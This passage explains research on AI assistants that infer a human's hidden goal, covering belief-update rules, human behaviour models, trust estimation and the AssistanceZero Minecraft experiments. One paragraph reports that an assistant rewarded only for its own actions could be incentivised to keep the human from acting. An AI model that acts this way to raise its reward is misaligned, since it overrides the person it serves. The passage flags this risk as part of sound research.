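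Either rule can serve as the last stage of a deeper search. In *sparse sampling*, the assistant considers each of its actions, randomly samples a few actions the human might take next, updates its belief for each sample, and repeats the process from there. After a fixed number of rounds, called the depth, it uses a myopic rule to value the situations it has reached. This lets the assistant take into account that asking a question can improve its belief and so lead to a better choice later. Fern and colleagues did not include questions in their experiments, but they expected a small amount of search to handle them.

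In the tea-and-coffee example, looking one step ahead corrects one of the two mistakes. At a belief of 0.941, it lowers the value of waiting from 0.9 to 0.853, so the assistant correctly prepares the drink. Correcting the other mistake requires looking further ahead. The table gives the values at a belief of 0.5, with the search considering both possible human steps each time and using QMDP at the end.

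| Steps of look-ahead | Ask | Wait | Choice at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (QMDP alone) | 0.7 | 0.9 | wait |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | wait |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | tie |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.656 | ask |

Each step of look-ahead removes some of the optimism, because the assistant accounts for one more turn of uncertainty before assuming it knows the goal. Searching three steps ahead is easy in a kitchen with three actions, but each extra step multiplies the number of imagined futures by the number of actions times the number of samples. With five actions and two samples, there are 10 futures at depth 1 and 1,000 at depth 3.

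A designer can also do the heavy computation in advance by training a policy that responds directly to the belief. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) does this for controls that a person and a machine share. Its learned policy takes in the whole distribution over goals, the state and the context, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 that sets how to blend the person's input with an expert controller's. The designer doesn't have to derive a rule by hand for turning uncertainty into assistance, but the policy depends on its training.

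### Early tests with people

Twelve students tested myopic assistants for Fern and colleagues by playing a doorman game and a cooking game. In each doorman trial, the player started from the center of the grid, and the software randomly picked a goal and one of two myopic rules.

The assistant saved 55% of the player's actions with rollout and 51% with QMDP. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%. An assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%, because the player always had to open the first door. Rollout therefore achieved a little over half of the possible improvement over random help.

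These figures also allow a rough comparison with the theory. If perfect help leaves the player only the first door, and that door is 22% of the work, an average trip has about four and a half doors. Players with the rollout assistant opened about two, one more than with perfect help. For three equally likely goals, the coarsened posterior rule allows at most one rejected offer per trip, because $\log_2 3$ is about 1.58 and the number of offers must be whole. The rollout assistant came close to the same number, though it used a different rule and helped imperfect players.

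The comparison between rollout and QMDP is less informative because the rollout assistant used its updated model of each player, while the QMDP assistant kept a default model throughout to save computation. Fern and colleagues suggest that the updated model explains the four-point difference. QMDP took 0.002 seconds per action, compared with 0.056 for rollout.

In the cooking game, players prepared one of eight dishes from ingredients on two shelves and had to put away any ingredient the assistant fetched by mistake. With the default human model, rollout saved 64% of the players' actions and QMDP saved 54%.

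Fern and colleagues noticed that rollout intervened more readily, while QMDP tended to wait until one dish was much more likely than the others. The jar example suggests why. Rollout gives the assistant no credit for help it could provide later, so it has less reason to wait. In this game, waiting seems to have hurt performance more than the occasional wrong ingredient did.

Savings were lower in an earlier version of the cooking game. In 2006, Fern and colleagues used seven recipes and again tested twelve people, and both rules saved only about 41%, with no significant difference between them. They attributed the lower savings to recipes that shared most of their ingredients, which made the dishes hard to tell apart, and to the extra work of returning a wrong ingredient. The size of the benefit, and which rule does better, thus depend on details such as the choice of recipes.

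The researchers measured savings in both games against the best possible play without an assistant, because they lacked the resources to also record people playing alone. This probably understates the benefit, since real players do not always take the shortest route. In the doorman game, savings were still about 50% when players took poor routes, and players said they liked that the assistant tolerated these routes.

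The researchers assigned the players' goals, however, because people in informal trials had changed their minds partway through, which the model does not allow. The results therefore do not show how well the assistants would help someone who starts making tea and then decides on coffee. Twelve graduate students from one department, each tested in a single session, are also a narrow sample of the people an assistant might help.

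### A file system and a simulated user

The third experiment used a more practical task, opening and saving files. Bao, Herlocker and Dietterich had already built a program that recommends three folders and takes the user straight to the first. If that is the right folder, the user needs no clicks. Reaching either of the other two takes one click. Their program predicted only once per request and considered only folders the user had visited before and the folders containing them.

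Fern and colleagues changed both features. Their assistant used the rollout rule to revise its recommendations after every click, and it gave some probability to all 226 folders by mixing the original program's predictions with equal probabilities for every folder. The weight on the original predictions was the share of past requests that had gone to a folder the user had already visited. The assistant therefore expected new folders more often at the start of a project, and relied more on past habits as the user returned to the same folders more often.

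They ran the versions on 810 recorded requests and counted the average number of clicks:

| | One prediction per request | New predictions after each click |
|---|---|---|
| Previously visited folders only | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| All folders | 1.32 | 1.23 |

The original program is at the top left and the full assistant at the bottom right. The full assistant averaged 0.14 fewer clicks than the original program, a 10% reduction. Each change alone saved less than 0.06 clicks, so their combined effect was more than the sum of the two. This makes sense, because revising predictions helps more when the folder the user is heading for is among those the assistant considers. The original program had already reduced the average from 2.6 clicks with the standard Windows dialog, so most of the total saving came from good predictions and less from treating the task as assistance.

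The destinations in this experiment were real, but the simulated user never missed a shortcut or took a wrong turn, and the rollout assistant's predictions work best for that kind of user. A real person may overlook a useful shortcut or look in the wrong folder first, and either mistake would mislead an assistant that expected optimal behavior. The number of clicks also doesn't capture the effort of reading three new suggestions after each one.

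### What deeper search added

To find out how much the myopic rules lost by not looking further ahead, Fern and colleagues added sparse sampling to rollout in both games. They tested it on players simulated from the behavior they had recorded earlier, rather than on people again.

| Search | Doorman: actions saved | Doorman: seconds per action | Cooking: actions saved | Cooking: seconds per action |
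|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout only | 54% | 0.031 | 64% | 0.013 |
| Depth 2, one sample | 59% | 0.097 | 63% | 0.054 |
| Depth 2, two samples | 60% | 0.35 | 65% | 0.19 |
| Depth 3, one sample | 60% | 0.384 | 63% | 0.17 |
| Depth 3, two samples | 62% | 2.61 | 65% | 0.995 |

In the doorman game, the deepest search saved 8 percentage points more than rollout and took 84 times as long. In the cooking game, it took 77 times as long and made no significant difference. The measured computing time grew faster than linearly with the number of samples, although Fern and colleagues describe it as linear. Doubling the samples in the doorman game multiplied the time by 3.6 at depth 2 and 6.8 at depth 3, close to the factors of 4 and 8 that follow from sampling again at every level.

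The simulation favored the search because the assistant drew its samples from the same model that generated the players' actions, so it could predict them as well as possible. With real people, the extra 8 points in the doorman game might shrink, because a deeper search relies on the model for more steps. The comparison also stops at depth 3, and Fern and colleagues did not compute the optimal policy for either game. The experiments therefore show that the myopic rules lost little compared with a modest search, but not how far they were from the optimum.

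The search also had little to find in these games, because neither assistant could ask a question and the players' ordinary moves revealed their goals within a few steps. A myopic rule should do well under these conditions. The experiments do not test a task like the tea-and-coffee kitchen, where the human's movements are unreliable and the best first move is to ask.

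## Where does the model of the human come from?

The calculations so far took the human's policy as given, but in practice the designer has to choose or estimate it. The ways of doing this differ mainly in how much data about real people they need. An assumption about rational choice needs none, which suits an assistant that has not interacted with its user before, while imitating people requires recordings of their behavior.

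### People who usually choose well

The most common assumption is that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose better actions more often. Fern and colleagues write it as

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp\big(K\, Q(a, s, g)\big)}{Z(s, g)}.$$

$Q(a, s, g)$ is the total reward that a human with goal $g$ can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally without help. $Z(s,g)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. $K$ sets how reliably the human picks the best action, from choosing at random when $K = 0$ to almost always choosing the best when $K$ is large. Many papers call $K$ the temperature, although in physics, where the formula comes from, the temperature is $1/K$.

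To use the formula, the designer removes the assistant from the model of the world and solves the human's own MDP for each goal. This takes polynomial time in the number of states and goals, and the designer does it only once per application. Fern and colleagues argue that the assumption is realistic for many tasks where people want help, because these tasks are tedious but not difficult. For example, most people know how to find a folder on their computer. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) cites theoretical work that derives the same rule from a limit on how much information a person can process.

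$K$ determines how much the assistant learns from one human action. Suppose a human at the sink wants tea, and going to the wrong cupboard wastes two actions, each of which lowers the reward by 1. $Q$ is then 2 lower for the wrong cupboard, so the human goes to the right one with probability $1/(1 + e^{-2K})$. The table shows the results for an assistant that starts with even odds.

| $K$ | Chance of going to the right cupboard | One step towards tea multiplies the odds of tea by | Belief in tea after two such steps |
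|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| 0.69 | 80% | 4 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 88% | 7.4 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 98% | 55 | above 0.99 |

The row for $K = 0.69$ matches the human in the earlier tea-and-coffee example, where an assistant with even odds should ask. Raising $K$ to 1 makes watching slightly better than asking, at 0.711 against 0.7.

$K$ also depends on the units of reward. If the designer set the penalty for each wasted action to 2 instead of 1, a $K$ of 0.5 would describe the same behavior that a $K$ of 1 described before. A value that fits people in one task may therefore be wrong in another.

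### Correcting the assumption with a few observations

The Boltzmann formula gives equally good actions the same probability. If two routes to the tea are equally short, it predicts that each person will take each route half the time, but some players in the doorman game always kept to one path.

An assistant that helps the same person repeatedly can learn such habits. By the end of an episode it knows which goal the human reached, so it can record every action under that goal. It can then estimate $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ as the frequency with which the human took $a$ in state $s$ when pursuing $g$. With enough episodes, these frequencies converge to the true policy, but Fern and colleagues warn that this can be slow and that the assistant may perform poorly until then.

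Their solution, which they call *bootstrapping*, is to start from the Boltzmann policy and let observations gradually override it. They use a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard way to express uncertainty about a set of probabilities. It works like a tally of imaginary past observations. The designer chooses the size of the tally, $\alpha_0$, and divides it among the actions according to the Boltzmann policy:

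$$\alpha_i = \alpha_0\, \hat\pi(a_i \mid s, g).$$

Each time the human takes $a_i$ in state $s$ with goal $g$, the assistant adds 1 to $\alpha_i$. It then estimates the probability of $a_i$ in that state with that goal as $\alpha_i / \sum_j \alpha_j$.

Suppose $\alpha_0$ is 5 and the Boltzmann policy sends a tea drinker at the sink to the tea cupboard 80% of the time. The tally starts at 4 for the tea cupboard and 1 for the coffee cupboard. The human then goes to the coffee cupboard first and ends up with tea, perhaps because the cups are there. The tally becomes 4 and 2, and the estimated probabilities change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.67 and 0.33.

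If the assistant still gives this person an 80% chance of starting towards the coffee cupboard when they want coffee, the next step that way multiplies the odds of coffee by $0.8/0.33 = 2.4$, down from 4. After ten mornings with tea, six of which began at the coffee cupboard, the tally is 8 for the tea cupboard and 7 for the coffee cupboard. The same step then multiplies the odds by only 1.7, because the assistant has learned that this person's first step is weak evidence of which drink they want.

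Without the imaginary observations, the assistant would have estimated after the first morning that a tea drinker steps towards the tea cupboard with probability 0. If the human had stepped towards it the next day, the assistant would have ruled out that they wanted tea. With 50 imaginary observations, the first morning would have lowered the estimate only from 0.8 to 0.78, so the assistant would be slow to notice a real habit.

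The assistant keeps a separate tally for each combination of state and goal, so what it learns at the sink does not change its predictions at the fridge. The method therefore works best when people often return to the same situations. The cooking game had too many states for such updates, so its default human model was the Boltzmann policy without them. The savings there support the claim by Fern and colleagues that this policy is a good first guess, at least for simple tasks that people do well.

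### Copying recorded behavior

A designer who has recordings of human behavior doesn't need to assume that people choose well. In *behavior cloning*, a neural network learns to predict a person's action from the situation and the goal, much as an image classifier learns to predict a label from a picture.

Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people playing their Minecraft building game, in which each player has more than 20,000 possible actions. The five built houses in 18 episodes, with the target house displayed as a transparent blueprint. In half of the episodes they built alone. In the other half, an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint, and the two could communicate only by watching each other. The researchers trained one model on the solo episodes, one on the assisted episodes and one on all 18.

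They measured predictions by *cross-entropy*, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the action the person took, so lower is better. The model trained on all the data scored 1.89 on people building alone. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, this is equivalent to giving each action the person took a probability of about 15%.

With so few recordings, the score depended on several additions to the training:

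- Shuffling the block types creates extra examples. A stone house with a wooden roof becomes a wooden house with a stone roof, and the recorded actions change to match. Without this, the score worsened to 2.41.
- Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorization, made a similar difference. Without it, the score was 2.56.
- The network also received the person's previous action. Without it, the score was 2.40.
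- The network had a memory of earlier events in the episode. Without it, the score was 2.13.

The formal game assumes a memoryless human policy, but this network has memory. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that memory helps because one network can then represent people of different skill levels. After a few clumsy moves, for example, it can predict more of them. The goal is still the only hidden part of the POMDP, because the network computes its memory from the goal and from events that the assistant has also seen. But the assistant now has to use the history to predict the next move.

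### Adding planning to imitation

A cloned model only copies human behavior and does not represent what makes a house finished. piKL (Jacob et al., 2022) combines a cloned model with a planner. Laidlaw and colleagues use it to model a human who has familiar habits but also tries to complete the house.

The planner simulates many possible sequences of the human's actions. At each point in a simulation, it tries the action with the highest value of

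$$Q(s, a) + c\; \pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid s, g)\, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average reward that followed $a$ in earlier simulations, $N(a)$ is the number of times the planner has tried $a$, and $N$ is the total number of tries. The second term is a bonus for actions that the cloned model considers likely, and it shrinks as the planner tries them. The model then picks actions in line with how often the planner tried them. A large $c$ keeps the result close to the cloned model, and a small $c$ favors reward.

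For a single decision, a simpler formula has a similar effect. De Peuter and Kaski give it as a general rule for human choice:

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; p(a)\, \exp\big(\beta\, u(a)\big).$$

Here $p(a)$ is how likely the action is by habit, $u(a)$ is how good it is, and $\beta$ plays the role of $K$. Suppose a cloned model assigns a probability of 0.5 to placing a correct wall block, 0.4 to placing a correct roof block, and 0.1 to breaking a block that belongs there. The first two earn +1 and the last earns −1. With $\beta = 1$, the probabilities become 0.55, 0.44 and 0.015. The mistake is now much less likely, but the ratio of wall to roof placements is unchanged. The Boltzmann formula without a habit term would make walls and roofs equally likely.

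The piKL planner assigns zero probability to actions it never tries, so the cross-entropy becomes infinite if a real person takes even one of them. To use piKL as a human model, Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the planner's output with an approximation of what it would produce after unlimited simulations, which gives every action a nonzero probability.

### Eight models compared with real players

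Laidlaw and colleagues compared three cloned models, the three piKL models built on them, and two models that learned from reward alone. One of these two used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a bonus for randomness that makes the model approximately Boltzmann-rational. The other used AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with planning. The table shows how well each model predicted people's actions and how much of a house it built alone.

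| Model | Cross-entropy, people building alone | Cross-entropy, people with an assistant | Built after 10 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Cloned, solo data | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% | 58% |
| Cloned, assisted data | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% | 71% |
| Cloned, all data | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo data | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% | 82% |
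| piKL, assisted data | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all data | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | | | 80% | 95% |

The reward-based models predicted people very badly. PPO did worse than a random guess among 20,000 actions, which would have a cross-entropy of about 9.9 with natural logarithms. Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and building a house offers many chances to make them. A person can place the blocks in almost any order for the same total reward, so training a model on reward doesn't teach it which order people prefer. The model also learns to work fast. After three minutes, the PPO model had built 79% of the house, while real people had built 25%. People stop to look at the blueprint, but Laidlaw and colleagues trained the AlphaZero model with a small penalty for doing nothing.

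The cloned models had the opposite problem. They predicted people well but built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to *compounding errors*. The cross-entropy test scores the model's predictions one at a time, in situations that real people reached. When the model builds alone, each of its mistakes changes the situation it faces next. If it had a 2% chance per step of doing something no player in the recordings did, it would have only a 13% chance of getting through 100 steps without such a mistake. After that mistake, it is in a situation the recordings don't cover, and it may stall or make more mistakes.

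The planner in piKL can recover because it has information about which blocks are still missing. This brought the model's building speed close to that of real people but made its predictions slightly worse. Part of the match is by design, however, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried three values of $c$ and chose 30, with which the model had built 44% of the house after five minutes, compared with 42% for people. The model had built 60% with a value of 10 and 36% with a value of 50.

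The recordings also allow a limited test of the assumption that people act as if they were alone. On assisted play, the cloned model scored 2.15 when trained on solo episodes and 2.06 when trained on assisted ones. Training on all the episodes improved the score on both kinds of play, so more data helped more than training only on the matching kind. But the players could not talk to the helper and had little time to get used to working with it, and five players are too few to say much about how people differ. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the piKL model trained on all the data to train their assistant.

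### Traits that the assistant cannot see

So far, the designer has settled on one human policy for each goal before the assistant starts. If the assistant does not know which kind of person it is helping, the designer can add the unknown trait to the hidden state, as Zhu and colleagues did with forgetfulness. If $z$ is the trait, the assistant keeps a joint belief about the goal and the trait and updates both from the same action:

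$$b'(g, z) \;\propto\; b(g, z)\, \pi(a \mid s, g, z).$$

Suppose a careful person steps towards the right cupboard 90% of the time and a distracted one steps towards either cupboard at random. Tea and coffee are equally likely, and so are the two kinds of person. After one step towards the tea cupboard, the assistant's probability that the person wants tea is 0.7, compared with 0.9 if it knew the person was careful. The assistant learns nothing from this step about whether the person is careful, because both kinds of person were equally likely to take it when the drink was unknown. After a second step towards the tea cupboard, the probability of tea is 0.80 and the probability that the person is careful is 0.62. If the second step had been towards the coffee cupboard, the probability that the person is careful would have fallen to 0.26.

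De Peuter and Kaski use this approach for problems that a person has never faced before, such as an architect designing a house for new clients. The assistant has no earlier recordings to learn from, and people are usually unaware of their own biases, so the assistant must infer both the goal and the biases during the task. It mostly suggests actions, and the human decides whether to take them.

Their human model applies the Boltzmann rule twice. The human first picks an action $a$ of their own, and then switches to the recommended action $a'$ with probability

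$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta_2\,[Q(a') - Q(a)]\big)}.$$

Recognizing a good suggestion is easier than thinking of one, so one experiment set $\beta_2$ to ten times the value for the first choice. If the value for the first choice is 2, then $\beta_2$ is 20, and the human accepts a suggestion that is better by 0.1 about 88% of the time. Biases enter through $Q$, which reflects the problem as the human sees it rather than as it is.

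In the first experiment, simulated people planned a day trip by choosing among 100 attractions. The assistant could not see their goal, which consisted of the topics that interested them and how much they were willing to pay. About half had an *anchoring bias*, which made them refuse to add any attraction more than 500 meters from their current route. An assistant that did not know about this bias could mistake a refusal to visit a distant museum for a dislike of museums.

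Over 75 runs, the advising assistant led to significantly better trips than all the baselines after at least 18 interactions with the person. The baselines included assistants that first learned the goal and then planned the trip themselves. De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage to the person's ability to reject bad advice. They also tested versions that assumed everyone had the anchoring bias or that nobody did, and both did significantly worse after 11 interactions. The bias made no difference earlier because there were still attractive places nearby.

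In the second experiment, a simulated manager controlled the stock of three products. The hidden trait was a number measuring how much the manager overestimated or underestimated demand. Over 20 runs, managers earned 185.5 on average with advice and 123.7 without it. A planner that knew the true rewards and made every decision itself averaged 187.6. As in the first experiment, inferring the bias worked better than assuming a particular one.

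Both experiments drew their simulated people from the same family of models that the assistant used to interpret them. The experiments show that inferring a bias is worthwhile when the designer has described the possible biases correctly, but they do not test whether real people fit the description. De Peuter and Kaski say that a perfect model of a human is unlikely. They also cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behavior does not always reveal both a person's rewards and their biases. For example, if every museum were far from the route, an assistant could not tell a dislike of museums from anchoring by watching which attractions the person added.

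### Trust that changes during the task

A goal or a bias stays the same throughout an episode in these models, but a person's trust in the assistant can change because of what the assistant does. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) estimates how trust changes when a person supervises a simulated robot that collects objects from grocery shelves. For each object, the robot either tries by itself or asks the person to take over by remote control. If it tries, the person can let it continue or interrupt. The goal is known, so the only hidden variable is trust, which is either high or low.

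The researchers estimated the model from the behavior of 33 people, each with 71 objects. The robot successfully collected objects behind obstacles 75% of the time. For these objects, people with high trust let the robot continue with probability 0.94, and people with low trust did so with probability 0.43. A failure with one of these objects changed high trust to low trust with probability 0.33, and a success changed low trust to high trust with probability 0.64. Success with an easy object did not restore trust.

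Because trust changes, the belief update needs two steps. The assistant first applies Bayes' rule to what the person did, and then accounts for how the event changed their trust. The estimated probability that a person starts with high trust is 0.82. If the person interrupts the first attempt at a difficult object, Bayes' rule lowers this belief to 0.32, since people with low trust interrupt far more often. Accounting for the effect of a bad experience lowers it to 0.30. The update formula in the paper leaves out the first step and gives 0.57.

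The robot earned 3 points for collecting an object, 1 for asking for help, 0 if the person interrupted and −4 for a failure. The best policy was to try every easy object, but to try a difficult one only if the belief in high trust was above about 0.73. A myopic calculation, which counts only the immediate reward, gives the same threshold. If the person lets the robot continue, trying a difficult object earns $0.75 \times 3 - 0.25 \times 4 = 1.25$ points on average. Allowing for the chance of an interruption reduces this to 1.18 with high trust and 0.54 with low trust. The average of these two values, weighted by the belief, equals the 1 point for asking when the belief in high trust is 0.73. Planning for future trust therefore seems to have changed the policy very little.

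In a second experiment, 18 other people worked with this policy and with one that ignored trust and never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the trust-based policy and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007). These results come from real people, unlike De Peuter and Kaski's, though in a single task with a simulated robot.

The model is less certain than the scores suggest. Mangalindan and colleagues propose that asking for help with a difficult object can repair trust, because they estimate a 0.13 probability that a person moves from low to high trust after such a request. The uncertainty on that estimate is 0.17, so the true effect could be zero. The estimates for low trust are generally the least precise, since people seldom reached that state. Calling the hidden variable "trust" is also an interpretation, though the estimated probability of high trust rose with people's ratings of how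 much they trusted the robot.

Fern and colleagues suggested in 2014 that an assistant should infer the goal together with other hidden properties of the person, such as how responsive they are to help. Each yes-or-no property doubles the hidden part of the state. The doorman game has 735 combinations of world state and goal, which would become 1,470 with one such property and more than 750,000 with ten. The designer would also need to know how each property affects behavior. Data from 33 people with 71 trials each were not enough to settle this for trust alone.

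## Can the problem be solved when there are very many possible goals?

Most of the assistants described so far kept a probability for every possible goal and updated all of them after each human action. That works for three destinations, eight dishes or 226 folders, but the Minecraft building game of Laidlaw and colleagues has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, too many for any computer to list. Their method, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict the goal piece by piece and plans with those predictions.

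### The building game

The game takes place on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The goal is a house that only the human can see. At every step, each player can do nothing, move one position, break a block or place one. Only a small share of the roughly 20,000 actions is possible at any step, because players have a limited reach and cannot, for example, break air.

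The houses come from an earlier project that asked people to build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank the larger ones to fit and kept separate sets for training and testing, so memorizing the training houses would help an assistant little in the tests. An assistant can dig out a foundation knowing hardly anything about the goal, but it needs to know a lot to add the final decorations.

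The reward depends on the *edit distance* $d(s, \theta)$, the smallest number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to turn the current state $s$ into the goal house $\theta$. Each step earns the reduction in this distance,

$$R = d(s_t, \theta) - d(s_{t+1}, \theta),$$

so a correct action earns +1 and an incorrect one −1. (The formula printed in the paper has the two terms the other way round, which would reward mistakes, but the text gives the signs used here.)

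Without discounting, these rewards add up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, whoever did the work. The reward doesn't directly count the human's effort. The assistant has a reason to help because help saves time, and time matters because training discounts rewards by 5% per step and an episode lasts at most 1,500 steps. If the assistant places a wrong block and the human breaks it ten steps later, the discounted rewards are −1 and $0.95^{10} \approx 0.6$, a net loss of 0.4.

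### Why a standard method learned to do almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first took a fixed human model trained by imitation, as described in the last section, and used PPO to look for a best response to it. PPO runs many episodes and makes actions more likely if they led to a higher total reward than expected. The assistant easily learned to build a house when it could see the goal, but it built almost nothing when the goal was hidden.

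The researchers blame noise in the reward. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that a wall continues and places a block there. This earns 0.2 on average, but 40% of the time it earns −1. The assistant also shares the rewards the human earns, so PPO has to work out which part of the total came from the assistant's block. Early in training most of the assistant's blocks are wrong, so PPO most readily learns that building lowers the reward.

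They tried to make the signal clearer by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped a little. But they warn that an assistant trained this way is no longer solving the assistance game and could be dangerous, because it may have an incentive to stop the human from acting. Suppose a house needs 100 more blocks and the human would place 60 of them. Under the shared reward, the assistant gains nothing by keeping the human away. If only its own blocks count, it can raise its reward from 40 to 100 by keeping the human away and placing all the blocks itself.

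Across 21 PPO configurations, the assistant built between −14.4% and 7.2% of the house, where a negative share means it did more damage than work. Some configurations also trained the network to predict the goal house, and the best of these built only 2.8%. Learning to predict the goal was therefore not enough while PPO still had to learn from noisy rewards how to act on the predictions.

### Predicting a house block by block

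AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go and chess. The rules of those games determine the position after each move and who has won. An assistant can't compute the next state or the reward with certainty, because the next state depends on the human's action and the reward depends on the hidden goal.

The AssistanceZero network fills in both gaps with predictions. It reads the history of states and actions, keeps a memory of it, and has four outputs, called *heads*:

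- The policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the total discounted reward from this point on.
- The goal head gives, for every position in the grid, a probability for each block type.
- The human action head gives a probability for each action the human could take next.

The goal head makes the number of goals manageable by outputting a probability for each of ten block types at each of 1,100 positions. That is 11,000 numbers, instead of one for each of the $10^{400}$ possible goals. These are enough to calculate an action's expected reward because the reward can be worked out one position at a time. If the goal head gives a probability of 0.9 that a stone block belongs at some position, placing one there has an expected reward of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, regardless of the rest of the house.

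Separate probabilities for each position cannot show how the positions depend on each other. If the walls are equally likely to be three or four blocks high, every position in the fourth row has a 0.5 probability of containing a block, although the row is either entirely full or entirely empty. The next prediction can reflect this dependence because the network makes it from a longer history. If the human breaks one block in the fourth row, the probabilities for the whole row can fall together. The trained assistant built some walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others.

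The assistant learns to predict the goal from simulated games instead of applying Bayes' rule. The computer chooses the house in each training game, so it can score the goal head's predictions against the right answer using cross-entropy. If 70% of the simulated games with the same history have stone at some position, the average penalty is lowest when the head gives stone a probability of 0.7 there. With enough games and a flexible enough network, the predictions approach the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give for each position, assuming the fixed human model and the training houses as the prior.

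### One step of the search

Before each move, the assistant imagines a number of possible futures with *Monte Carlo tree search*. It runs 100 simulations per move in training and 20 in tests, about as many as an older consumer graphics card can manage while the game is running. One simulation goes as follows:

1. Starting from the real history, the assistant picks the action with the highest score. The score is the piKL planner's formula from the last section, with the policy head in place of the cloned model and $c = 1$.
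2. It draws a human action at random from the probabilities of the human action head and works out the state that results from both actions.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the goal head's probabilities.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history that no simulation has reached before. The network evaluates this new history, and the value head stands in for everything that would follow.
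5. It adds up the rewards and the final estimate and uses the total to update the average value of every action along the path.

Suppose the assistant has run nine simulations. Four began with placing a roof block and had an average value of 0.6, four began with digging and averaged 0.7, and one began with moving and had a value of 0.5. The policy head gives these actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Adding the bonus gives scores of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80, so the tenth simulation begins with the roof block even though digging has a higher average. If the average for the roof block stays the same, the eleventh begins with digging. After the last simulation, the assistant favors the actions it tried most often.

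In step 3, the search estimates the reward for the human's action using the goal head's prediction after that action, because the human knows the goal and the action is therefore evidence about it. Suppose the goal head gives a probability of 0.3 that a block belongs at some position, and the simulated human then places one there. Using the earlier prediction would give an expected reward of −0.4, as if the human had probably made a mistake, and would ignore the evidence from the placement. The search scores the assistant's own action with the prediction before it, because that action reveals nothing about the goal.

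The search also adds each simulated human action to the history that the network uses for its next prediction. It can therefore favor an action because of what the human's response would reveal, which QMDP never does. With only 20 to 100 simulations, the search cannot look very far ahead, so it relies on the value head to estimate long-term effects.

### What the training optimizes

The assistant plays games against the human model, stores them, and adjusts the network to reduce a total penalty. For each time step $t$ with history $h_t$, the penalty is

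$$\begin{aligned}
&\lambda_1\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^{\text{search}}_t \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)\big) + \lambda_2\, \big(\hat V(h_t) - G_t\big)^2 - \lambda_3 \log \hat p(\theta \mid h_t) \\
&\quad + \lambda_4\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat p(\theta \mid h_t) \,\|\, \hat p_t(\theta)\big) - \lambda_5 \log \hat p(a^H_t \mid h_t),
\end{aligned}$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence and the $\lambda$s are weights. The five terms do the following:

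- The policy term moves the policy head towards the actions that the search preferred. The search starts from the policy head's suggestions and improves on them, and the improved version becomes the next target.
- The value term moves the value head towards $G_t$, the discounted reward that the two players went on to earn.
- The goal term is the penalty described above for giving the true house a low probability.
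- The stability term keeps the goal prediction close to $\hat p_t$, the prediction the network made when it played that game. Without it, the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently.
- The human action term penalizes the network for giving a low probability to what the human model did.

The goal and human action heads thus learn from direct comparisons with the right answer, and only the value head learns from the noisy reward. Training ran for 500 rounds, each with 64 steps in 256 parallel games, for a total of 8.2 million steps, or about 5,500 full-length episodes. The fixed human model makes this much practice possible, since the researchers had recorded only 18 episodes of real people.

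The AssistanceZero assistant built 25.2% of the house, but without a memory it built nothing useful (−0.6%). Removing only the stability term lowered its share to 18.1%, though this figure and the 25.2% are each uncertain by about 5 percentage points.

### Results with a simulated human

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant with the imitation-based human model in 1,000 episodes, on houses from the test set.

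| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human model alone) | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with an extra training signal for correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
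| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

With AssistanceZero, the human model took 21% fewer actions and the pair completed more of the house. That is 30% fewer human actions per percentage point of the house completed. Removing the search at test time made no difference, so the improvement does not come from extra computation during play. By the end of training, the policy head had already learned what the search could add.

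The results do not show how close this assistant is to the best response, which nobody can compute for a game of this size. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* says that AssistanceZero works well in practice, but that finding learning algorithms with a proof of optimal play remains an open problem.

### Compared with imitating people

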